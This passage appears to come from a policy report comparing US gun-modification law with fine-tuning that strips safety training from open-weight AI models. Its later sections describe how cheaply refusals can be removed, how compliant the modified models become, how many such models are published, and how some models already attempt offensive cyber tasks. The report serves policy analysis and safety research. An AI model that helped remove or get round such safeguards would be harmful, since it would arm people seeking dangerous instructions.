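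Everytown opposes the repeal. Smoking Gun cites ATF's finding that unlicensed sellers were the top source of guns for traffickers, appearing in 41% of trafficking investigations between 2017 and 2021. That finding is a good reason to pursue unlicensed dealers, but it does not establish that the presumptions helped to catch them.

The federal court in Texas struck down the entire rule on 12 June 2026, before ATF had finished replacing it, and on 13 August refused ATF's request to keep parts of the rule. NRA-ILA reports that the judge concluded ATF would not have issued those parts alone, and criticised the proposed replacement for keeping some of the same language. Comments on the proposal closed on 4 August, but ATF had not issued a final rule by mid-October, when Knighton wrote about the agency's appeal.

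### Does licensing reduce crime?

The evidence on gun sellers suggests that supervising them closely can reduce the supply of guns to criminals. Most of it concerns state laws, police operations or the conduct of individual shops, so it is of little use for judging the federal licence by itself.

In *Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking*, Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2009) compared guns that police had recovered in 54 US cities. Cities in states with strong regulation and oversight of dealers had less trafficking of guns from within the state. Other differences between the states could also explain this result, because states often have several strict gun laws together. Irvin and colleagues (2014) found lower rates of gun homicide in states that themselves license or inspect dealers, but their study has the same weakness.

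Studies of sudden changes are more persuasive. In the late 1990s, undercover police in Chicago caught dealers making illegal sales, and the city sued them. Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues estimated in *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (2006) that the flow of new guns to criminals in Chicago then fell by about 46%. A similar operation in Gary, Indiana, had no measurable effect. These studies measure the supply of recently sold guns, but criminals who cannot get a new gun may find an old one.

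The clearest test of the federal licence came in the 1990s, when Congress raised the fee from $30 to $200 for three years and tightened the application requirements. The number of licences fell from more than 280,000 in 1993 to under 110,000 by the end of the decade. Koper (2002), in *Federal Legislation and Gun Markets*, examined whether the dealers who left had been unusually important sources of crime guns, and could not establish that they had. Fewer dealers are easier to inspect, but a higher fee does not necessarily remove the worst ones. ATF reported in 2000 that about 1% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns it had traced to active dealers. Some of those shops simply sold a lot of guns, but the concentration is still a reason to inspect a few businesses closely rather than visit all of them equally.

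No known study measures whether licensing or inspecting gunsmiths reduces crime. The findings on dealers do not transfer easily, because a dealer can reduce crime by refusing to sell to a trafficker, whereas a gunsmith usually returns a gun to someone who already had it, without a background check. The licence could still help by making gunsmiths report thefts, mark home-made guns and keep records that police can use.

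A person who removes a model's safety training and publishes the result is closer to a gun dealer than to a gunsmith in that strangers get something they did not have before. The research on dealers is therefore the more relevant gun evidence, though a dealer, unlike someone who publishes a model, can see the buyer and refuse the sale.

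## Gun modifications that need prior approval or are banned

The National Firearms Act covers an owner who saws down a rifle's barrel at home, though the gunsmith licensing rules do not. The Act and a 1986 ban on new machine guns regulate changes by their effect on the weapon, and both apply to hobbyists as well as businesses. ATF stopped enforcing much of the Act in October 2026, but the machine-gun ban remains in full effect.

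### Approval before making

The National Firearms Act covers rifles with barrels under 16 inches, shotguns with barrels under 18 inches, and weapons made from a rifle or shotgun that are under 26 inches long overall. It also covers silencers, machine guns, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a miscellaneous group called "any other weapons", which includes guns disguised as pens. ATF's *Meaning of terms* defines barrel length as the distance from the muzzle to the face of the closed bolt, which an owner can usually check with a tape measure.

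The Act regulates the "making" of these weapons, and the definition of making includes altering an existing gun. Under section 5822 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, a private person must get approval before starting work. ATF's regulations set out the steps:

1. The maker sends ATF an application, called Form 1, that describes the planned weapon, including its calibre, barrel length and serial number.
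2. The maker attaches fingerprints and a photograph, pays any tax due and sends a copy of the form to the local police chief or sheriff.
3. ATF refuses the application if making or possessing the weapon would break the law.
4. If ATF approves, the approval itself registers the weapon in the maker's name. Only then may the maker cut the barrel.
5. The maker engraves the serial number on the weapon and keeps the approved form as proof of registration.

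The penalties for skipping these steps include up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine and loss of the weapon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026). A conviction can also bring a lifetime ban on owning guns. Possessing an unregistered weapon is a separate offence, so a later owner can be guilty too.

Transferring the weapon to someone else also needs approval, even if the maker earns nothing, because the Act's definition of "transfer" includes lending a weapon and giving it away. An owner doesn't need approval to leave a registered weapon with a qualified dealer or manufacturer for repair and then take it back.

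The National Firearms Act makes it easier for businesses than for hobbyists to make the weapons it covers. A hobbyist needs approval before making one, but a licensed manufacturer that has paid an annual tax of $500 or $1,000 does not. According to ATF, the manufacturer registers each day's weapons with a notice filed by the end of the next business day. The Gun Control Act, by contrast, puts the heavier duties on the manufacturer.

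Barrel length is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to danger. Congress was worried about weapons that criminals could hide, yet the Act does not cover ordinary handguns, which are easier to hide than a rifle with a 15-inch barrel. The original 1934 bill included handguns, but Congress removed them and kept the short rifles. A federal appeals court has since called the Act's definition of a firearm "both highly under- and over-inclusive".

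### The tax cut and the end of most enforcement

For most of the Act's history, the tax on making or transferring one of these weapons was $200. In 1934 that was worth about $5,000 in today's money, and Congress meant it to price the weapons off the market. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on 4 July 2025, cut the tax to zero from January 2026 for short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers and "any other weapons". Machine guns and destructive devices still carry the $200 tax. ATF (2026) brought its regulations into line with the new rates in a rule that took effect on 10 June 2026.

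Gun owners, companies and associations sued on the day Trump signed the bill, and 15 states later joined them. They argued that the Act was a tax law and that its registration rules, which Congress had kept, existed only to help collect the tax. With no tax to collect, they said, Congress had no constitutional basis for the rules.

Judge James Hendrix agreed on 5 August 2026. The Supreme Court had upheld the Act in 1937 under Congress's power to tax, and Hendrix reasoned that a tax must raise at least some revenue. The government argued that other powers could support the rules. Hendrix replied that Congress had not relied on its power over interstate commerce when it wrote them, and that a court could not add that basis afterwards. He did not decide whether the rules also violated the Second Amendment. His order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, and did not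 affect machine guns.

*United States v. Ardoin* (1994) complicates this reasoning. In that case, the appeals court that covers Texas upheld the registration of machine guns even though ATF was refusing to register new ones or accept tax on them. The court said the Act could rest on the "preserved, but unused, power to tax" or on the power over interstate commerce. CCRKBA's *Jensen v ATF* (2025), a filing in a second lawsuit that Hendrix decided at the same time, argues that *Ardoin* differs because Congress had not cut the tax to zero. That is a fair answer on the taxing power but a weaker one on the commerce power, and an appeal would have tested it.

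In a letter published by Senator Daines's office (2026), members of Congress urged the Justice Department to accept the ruling, which they said matched the position Congress took when it cut the tax. Buckeye Firearms Association's *Roberts v. ATF* (2026), a motion in another lawsuit, had made the same argument about the taxing power. Attorney General Todd Blanche let the ruling stand without an appeal and then extended it to everyone.

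On 9 October ATF (2026) announced that it would no longer enforce the approval, registration and tax-stamp rules for the four untaxed categories. It will still require registration in about 15 states whose own laws make people go through the federal process, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Buyers at gun shops must still fill in the usual form and pass a background check.

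*ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026) quotes ATF's open letter as saying the agency will run the Act "on a voluntary basis" for these weapons. Lickenbrock writes for Everytown's Smoking Gun site and opposes the change. In *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”* (2026), he predicts that more people will make untraceable silencers and short rifles at home, and notes that private sellers in some states can now pass them on without a background check. Both concerns are plausible, but it is too early for data. The statute has not changed, so a later attorney general could resume enforcing it against people the court order does not protect.

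Prior approval for short rifles therefore ended because of a flaw in its legal basis. Nobody had shown whether it kept these weapons from criminals. Congress could restore it by bringing back a tax or passing a new law under its power to regulate commerce.

### The 1986 machine-gun ban

Under federal law, a machine gun is a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle reloads itself but fires only once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. The definition does not depend on how fast a gun fires, how powerful it is or how many rounds it holds.

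Until 1986, a private person could make a machine gun with ATF's approval, as with a short-barrelled rifle. Congress then made it a crime to possess or transfer any machine gun that was not already lawfully possessed when the ban took effect on 19 May that year. Private people can still buy the older, registered ones if they get approval and pay the $200 tax. They can also still apply to make a new one, but ATF must refuse because possessing it would be illegal.

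The main exception is for federal, state and local government agencies and people acting on their authority. It lets the police and the armed forces have new machine guns. It also lets licensed manufacturers that have paid the special annual tax make machine guns for government customers. Licensed dealers can hold some as samples if a police force or other agency has asked in writing for a demonstration.

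The trade calls this document a "law letter". In May 2026 ATF proposed to simplify the letter and to restrict unregistered guns that government agencies supply to businesses, according to *ATF Proposes Streamlining Machine Gun Transfer Procedures for Licensees* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The proposal covers how licensed businesses make, hold and transfer these weapons, and would not open the market to private buyers.

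The table shows how federal law in December 2026 treated several changes that a private owner might make at home to an ordinary semi-automatic rifle or shotgun. State law may be stricter.

| Change | What the statutes require | Federal enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a new stock or a longer barrel | Nothing | None |
| Cutting a rifle's barrel to less than 16 inches | Approval and registration, no tax | Suspended, except in about 15 states |
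| Cutting a shotgun's barrel to less than 18 inches | Approval and registration, no tax | Suspended, except in about 15 states |
| Making a silencer for the gun | Approval and registration, no tax | Suspended, except in about 15 states |
| Making the gun fire automatically | Complete ban for private owners | Continues |
| Adding a bump stock | Nothing, since a 2024 court ruling | None |

### When a part counts as a machine gun

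The legal definition of a machine gun includes any single part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machine gun, and any combination of parts designed and intended for that purpose. Someone who has a *conversion part* but no gun has therefore committed the same offence as someone with a working automatic rifle.

The rule lets police act before anyone fits the part to a gun. Without it, a seller could supply the parts, leave the last step to the customer and say truthfully that he had never sold a machine gun. Similarly, the Act counts a part intended only for use in making a silencer as a silencer.

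The words "solely and exclusively" protect people who make and sell ordinary components. A common spring or pin may end up in an illegal conversion, but it isn't a machine gun because it has many other uses. This limit applies to single parts. An owner who has all the parts needed to assemble a machine gun may count as possessing one, even if none of the parts would qualify on its own.

The closest equivalent in AI is a small file of changes to a model's weights whose only use is to stop the model from refusing requests. A law could treat that file the same way as a model whose safeguards have already been removed. Ordinary fine-tuning software would be more like the spring, since people also use it to adapt models for tasks such as hotel bookings.

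### Bump stocks and the meaning of "automatically"

A *bump stock* is an accessory that uses a semi-automatic rifle's recoil to help the shooter fire very quickly. For years ATF told manufacturers that most versions were not machine guns. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas fired into a concert crowd with rifles fitted with bump stocks and killed 60 people. In December 2018 ATF classed bump stocks as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a gun-shop owner in Texas, handed in two and challenged the rule in court.

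In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Cargill. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a rifle with a bump stock still fires one shot for each function of the trigger, because the trigger has to reset before each shot, and that the bump stock only shortens the time between shots. He added that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the other hand.

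Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, focused on what the shooter does. She argued that a shooter with a bump stock pulls the trigger once, keeps up the pressure and gets a continuous stream of bullets, which is what Congress meant to ban. Justice Samuel Alito voted with the majority but accepted that a bump stock can have the same deadly effect as a machine gun, and pointed out that Congress could change the law, which it has not done. ATF deleted the bump-stock wording from its regulations in a final rule that took effect on 6 May 2026 (ATF, 2026).

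The majority and the dissent both claimed to apply a test of function, but the majority meant the function of the trigger and the dissent meant the function of the weapon. A definition based on mechanism is predictable, but a designer can get the same result with a different mechanism. A definition based on results, such as a maximum rate of fire, would have covered bump stocks, but it might also have covered an ordinary rifle fired by a very fast shooter.

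Lawmakers would face the same choice with modified models. A ban only on further training that removes refusals would miss people who get the same result by editing the weights directly. If the law instead banned the result, someone would have to decide how often a model may answer dangerous requests before its safeguards count as removed.

### Kits and "readily converted"

The Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm covers any weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon. In the 2010s, companies sold kits that combined an unfinished frame, similar to the blanks described earlier, with nearly all the other parts needed for a pistol, and buyers finished the guns at home.

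ATF's 2022 rule, which also required gunsmiths to mark home-made guns, treated some gun parts kits as firearms. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule before it took effect. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, as when a novelist calls a manuscript a novel or a shopper calls a flat-packed table a table. One company's "Buy Build Shoot" kit contained all the parts of a pistol, and a person who had never seen it before could finish the gun in under half an hour with common tools. Gorsuch readily called this kit a weapon. He also noted that the statute expressly covers starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet.

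The ruling is narrow because the challengers had argued that the rule was invalid for every kit and every unfinished frame, so the government could win by showing that the statute covers some of them. The Court left products that are harder to classify for later cases. In dissent, Thomas argued that Congress had chosen to regulate finished frames and receivers and that ATF had no power to add unfinished ones. Judge O'Connor's later decision against the same rule rested on constitutional grounds that the Supreme Court had not considered.

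To decide what "readily" means, ATF's regulations list eight factors:

- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what knowledge and skill it requires
- what tools it requires
- whether the person needs more parts, and how easily they can get them
- how much it costs
- how much of the object the person has to change
- whether the work would damage the object or stop it working

No factor has a fixed threshold. A kit that takes 20 minutes to finish clearly counts as a firearm and a solid block of metal clearly doesn't, but the seller of something in between may have to ask ATF, which will examine a sample on request. Its answer generally applies only to the item as submitted, including any tools and instructions sold with it.

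The Supreme Court had been more lenient with an earlier kit. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), a company sold a pistol together with a shoulder stock and a 21-inch barrel. A buyer could use the parts to build a legal pistol or a legal long rifle, but could also make a short-barrelled rifle by attaching the stock without changing the pistol's barrel. The Court held that selling the parts together did not count as making a short-barrelled rifle. The parts had an obvious lawful use, whereas a pistol kit has almost no use except making a pistol.

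The machine-gun definition uses a different verb, covering a weapon that someone can "readily restore" to automatic fire. *Restore* suggests a gun that fired automatically before, such as a disabled military weapon. An ordinary semi-automatic rifle is not a machine gun merely because a skilled person could convert it. The challengers in *VanDerStok* warned that ATF's reasoning might turn millions of owners of such rifles into criminals. The Court answered that the government did not regard those rifles as machine guns, and that nothing in the Court's decision suggested otherwise.

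If Congress applied "readily converted" to AI, the rule might apply to the original developer. Removing safety training is now so cheap and easy that, under ATF's factors, many released models would count as readily convertible before anyone modified them. Replacing "converted" with "restored" might not help, because a model usually refuses far less before its safety training, so removing that training is arguably a restoration.

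### Stabilising braces

A *stabilising brace* attaches to the back of a heavy pistol and straps to the shooter's forearm. The company that submitted the first brace to ATF, in November 2012, described it as an aid for people with disabilities or limited strength. ATF concluded that the brace did not turn a pistol into a rifle. Many shooters found that they could also rest a brace against the shoulder, which made the pistol look and work much like a short-barrelled rifle.

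The law defines a rifle as a weapon "intended to be fired from the shoulder", so whether a braced pistol counted as a rifle depended on intent. ATF judged later designs one at a time and classed some braced pistols as rifles. In 2021 it proposed a scoring worksheet, which drew more than 237,000 comments. Many commenters complained that the worksheet was too complex.

ATF dropped the worksheet and in January 2023 issued a rule with six factors. ATF's *Removing Factoring Criteria for Firearms with Attached “Stabilizing Braces”* (2026) describes them and what followed. Four factors concerned the weapon itself, such as its weight, length and sight position. The other two were how the manufacturer marketed it and how people in general were likely to use it. Owners whose pistols now counted as short-barrelled rifles had until 31 May 2023 to register them tax-free. They could instead fit a longer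 barrel, permanently remove the brace, hand the gun in or destroy it.

Courts began blocking the rule within months. One judge suspended it nationwide in November 2023, and another struck it down in June 2024, calling all six factors "impermissibly vague". A federal appeals court objected that ATF had not explained how much surface area a brace needed to let someone fire the gun from the shoulder, how it would weigh marketing material, or how it would decide which users were representative.

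These last two factors were a particular problem for owners because they made criminal liability depend on facts an owner might not know. A person could buy a pistol, never put it to the shoulder, and still be a felon because of an advertisement or the way other people used theirs. The factors did have a reasonable purpose, since a seller can call almost anything a brace.

ATF now accepts that the rule caused confusion and says it never actively enforced it. According to an ATF notice, people who had applied to register braced pistols could withdraw their applications until 10 November 2025. In May 2026 the agency proposed to delete the six factors and go back to judging each design separately, which would remove a bad test but not give owners a better one. How ATF classifies a braced pistol matters much less because of the October decision on short-barrelled rifles, which means that in most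 states ATF no longer requires registration either way.

### Recovered conversion parts and home 3D printing

Conversion parts are clearly machine guns under the law, so they are a better test of whether a clear ban works. ATF took 814 of them into custody between 2012 and 2016 and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021, an increase of 570%, according to its national trafficking assessment.

A later volume of the assessment counts parts that police recovered and reported to ATF. The number rose from 658 in 2019 to 5,816 in 2023. This count and the earlier one measure different things and cannot be combined into one trend, but both rise steeply.

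Some of the increase probably comes from better detection. The parts are small, and an officer who has never seen one could easily miss it. ATF has trained police to recognise them, so a part that went unnoticed in 2015 might appear in the 2023 figures. But training alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold rise.

The supply of conversion parts changed over this period, though the law on them did not. Sellers abroad offered the parts cheaply online, often under misleading descriptions, and home 3D printers let people make them without a machine shop or a supplier. The totals do not show how much of the rise came from printing and how much from imports. In September 2024 President Biden set up a federal task force on conversion parts and 3D-printed guns.

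A person who prints a part at home has no licence to lose and keeps no records, so ATF's inspections and traces are of little use. Police mostly find these parts after stopping or arresting someone, or at the scene of a shooting.

The ban still has some value. Prosecutors can charge people for possessing a conversion part, without waiting for a shooting, and for selling the parts in bulk. Reputable businesses do not stock them. There would presumably be many more without the ban, although the figures do not measure how many. Even with a severe penalty and an unusually clear definition, their number grew rapidly once they became cheap and easy to make. The same could happen with AI models whose safeguards have been removed, which cost almost nothing to copy. Some states have responded to conversion parts by regulating manufacturers of pistols that are easy to convert.

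## What fine-tuning changes in a released model

Removing a model's safety training mostly changes which requests it will answer, rather than its knowledge or skill. In that respect, it is more like removing a gun's lock than converting the gun to fire automatically. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skill, but OpenAI gained little when it tried this on its own open-weight model with a large budget.

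### Five kinds of change

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers can raise the risk from a model by improving its capabilities or weakening its safety features, and can do either by accident. A lot of fine-tuning makes a model no more dangerous, so a comparison with guns needs to distinguish five kinds of change.

Most people who modify a model want to adapt it to a particular task or language. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of minority languages. A large developer is unlikely to produce separate versions for hundreds of languages, but groups of volunteers can fine-tune a downloaded model for their own, which makes it more capable and leaves nobody worse off.

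Other modifiers restore behaviour that a model has lost. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop can make it less accurate, for example, and further training can recover some of that accuracy. Restoration is harder to identify when a developer trained the behaviour out on purpose. In 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity could reasonably call that a repair, but OpenAI researchers list it among "uncensored" models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, censored its answers heavily in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Retraining it to answer as openly in Chinese would probably expose knowledge it already has.

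A modifier can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and the models then complied with more harmful requests. Researchers cited by Casper and colleagues have since investigated whether the cause is how closely the new training data resemble the original safety data. According to Özcan and colleagues, standard tests often fail to flag the loss, so a company that tuned a model for hotel bookings might never learn that its refusals had weakened.

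People can be paid to remove a model's safety training. One AI service paid an independent modifier to strip the refusals from a model from the French company Mistral. The modified model reportedly refused 2.2% of test requests, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

Finally, fine-tuning can add dangerous knowledge or skill. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, trained its GLM-5.3 model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model then scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu was training its own model, but a modifier with enough money could try the same with somebody else's released weights.

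### What removing refusals costs and achieves

Removing a released model's safety training is cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites one team that stripped most of it from a large model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Another team needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. In May 2026 the head of an AI security company told WYSU that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 could remove a model's safety training. The largest models need more computing, but the congressional committees estimated that even Zhipu's newest model would take only a few thousand dollars.

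Sokhansanj also tested how well removal works by giving 20 modified models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe prompts, including requests for criminal instructions and election disinformation. GPT-5 classified the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with a human reader 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For directly harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

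The gap is too large to dismiss, but the averages are rough. The control group had only five unmodified models, and one of them complied with 39% of the prompts. Partial answers counted as compliance. The test also measured only whether the models would answer, so a model that gave useless instructions could still score highly.

A smaller pilot test of terrorist misuse points to the same conclusion. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports on the test and describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on safety-removed models.

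### Whether the model gains any ability

*Capability* here means what a model can do when it attempts a task, and *willingness* means how often it attempts the task when asked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to separate the two. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which was about to release its gpt-oss models and wanted to know the worst that someone could do with the larger one. They imagined an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars.

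The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

Some biology scores rose sharply. One test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, a skill the team had specifically trained.

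The hacking results are more informative because the released model had never refused those tests. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, and its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking did little to fix these.

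The retrained model scored below o3, an OpenAI model that customers could already use, on nearly every test. On a set of external biology tests, it roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by three to five points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the danger level OpenAI calls "High".

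OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. The team concedes that its training sets were fairly small and its software tools simple, and that it did not try putting back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The model had already been through much similar training, which probably left less to gain. A modifier who started with a less thoroughly trained model might do better, and Zhipu's work on GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer with enough resources can improve a model through specialised training. The experiment is good evidence that removing refusals leaves capability largely intact, but weaker evidence that nobody can add dangerous skill.

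Fine-tuning can change a model's attitudes with little effect on its general abilities. *Bioalignment* (2026) provides a harmless example, in which researchers fine-tuned two small models to view biological systems more favourably. The models' attitudes shifted, but their scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. One of the models needed only 544 training examples.

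For a user, though, a model that refuses to do something can be no more useful than one that can't do it. Removing refusals can therefore greatly increase what a user can do, up to the limit of the model's existing capabilities. A weak model without refusals may pose little more risk than a search engine, but removing refusals from a model that can plan a cyberattack could be dangerous.

Some models with their safeguards removed may also encourage users as well as comply with their requests. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told WYSU that some of them respond to talk of building a bomb with bubbly encouragement. Hunter worries about the effect on isolated people. Such encouragement can do harm even if fine-tuning adds no knowledge to the model.

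### Locks and mechanisms

Removing the lock from a gun doesn't change how it fires, but altering the mechanism may make the gun do something new. The table matches each kind of fine-tuning with the most similar work on a gun.

| Change to the model | Nearest work on a gun | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting it to a task or language | Fitting a stock or trigger to suit the owner | Capability, usually harmlessly |
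| Restoring lost behaviour | Replacing a worn part | Capability or willingness, back towards an earlier level |
| Weakening refusals by accident | Adjusting a trigger and leaving the safety catch unreliable | Willingness |
| Removing safety training on purpose | Taking off the lock | Willingness |
| Adding dangerous knowledge or skill | Making a semi-automatic rifle fire automatically | Capability |

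Gun law is awkward to copy directly for fine-tuning. Federal law requires licensed dealers to supply a lock or similar device with most handguns, but it doesn't require the buyer to use it. The strict federal rules, on machine guns and short-barrelled rifles, apply to changes in the weapon itself. A close copy of those rules would cover a modifier who taught a model to write cyberattacks, but not one who only removed its refusals.

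The lock comparison also understates what safety removal does. A gun lock keeps children and thieves from using the gun, and the owner has the key. A model's refusals apply to everyone, including the person who downloaded it, and no user has an authorized way to turn them off. Removing a gun lock unlocks one gun, whereas publishing a model with its refusals removed unlocks it for everyone who downloads it.

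### Recent Chinese models that refuse little

Fine-tuning can only remove safeguards that a model already has, and the leading Chinese open-weight models have barely any against hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two tests of Zhipu's June 2026 model. CAISI first sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, without the malicious framing, and it refused none of them.

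The UK government's AI Security Institute also reports, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, a few days before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work either. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers,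 so a well-run company would be a harder target.

Neither institute tested these models with their safeguards removed. This probably matters little for hacking, because the models already attempted nearly every task. OpenAI similarly found that gpt-oss never refused its hacking tests. A rule aimed only at people who remove refusals would therefore miss a model that already complied with hacking requests when its developer released it.

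In biology, removing GLM-5.2's safeguards would make a difference, because the model still refused some sensitive questions when CAISI tested it. It answered such questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so the test does not show how much help GLM-5.2 could give with its safeguards removed.

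CAISI calls its results on safeguards a lower bound because a user with the weights can remove the model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers should assess the range of versions other people could make, not only the one they release. Training a model to resist such changes offers limited help so far because the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

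### How many safety-removed models there are

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, but estimates differ because researchers count different things. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, searched for 15 such terms and the names of 41 popular models. 10a Labs used a longer list of terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, then used GPT-5 to sort the results into original models, repackaged copies and false matches.

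| Source | What the source counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Model pages that matched the keywords, after filtering by type of model | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Candidate models from the searches | 2025 | 17,104, of which about 11,000 were safety-removed according to 10a Labs |
| 10a Labs | Original safety-removed models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
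| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of safety-removed models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
| WYSU | Models altered by one common method | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

The best available estimate of how many times people have removed a model's safety training and published the result is 3,471. The larger totals include copies, and Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which probably matched some models that nobody had altered to stop refusing. 10a Labs relied on GPT-5's sorting, which no human checked, and counted only models on Hugging Face, so it missed private copies and models on other hosts.

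All these totals are small compared with the more than two million models of all kinds that Hugging Face held in September 2025. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular version of Qwen. Download counts may overstate the number of users, since one person can download the same model many times.

However, production has sped up. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original safety-removed models a month before software that automates the job became available in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. By March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts had published one. Most of these modifiers don't operate like a gunsmith's shop, since 61% of the accounts had published only one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies.

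The counts are a poor measure of danger. About 41% of the models and copies that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. The models that worry governments are far larger, and CAISI ran one of them, GLM-5.2, on data-centre chips. A count of the safety-removed models that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon would be much more useful to a regulator than the total, but nobody has published one.

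### Legitimate uses of models that refuse less

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend one of these models. GPT-5 classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. Chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents, at 16% each.

Security work is the strongest case for a model that refuses less. A company testing its own defences needs the same exploit as a criminal, and often asks for it in the same words. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) argues that safety training fails cybersecurity because it does not distinguish between fields or between levels of potential harm.

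Some security work doesn't require a model with its safeguards removed. Hugging Face was able to analyse July's attack on its systems with GLM-5.2. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Many security teams could probably use a released model as it is, at least while developers leave this kind of work largely unrestricted.

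Moderators and police have similar needs. A company testing its filter for scams or threats needs realistic examples, which it can't get from a model that refuses to write them. The security executive who spoke to WYSU mentioned catching bad actors as a legitimate use, and Hunter said police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

A poisons specialist may need to know the lethal dose of a common drug, and a virologist may need to discuss how a pathogen spreads. A model that refuses such questions as dangerous is of little use to either. A developer could give verified professionals wider access to a closed model, so these users do not necessarily need one without any refusals. But *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes graded access for biologists, notes that little guidance exists on how to grant such access and that most policies assume a model is either public or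 private.

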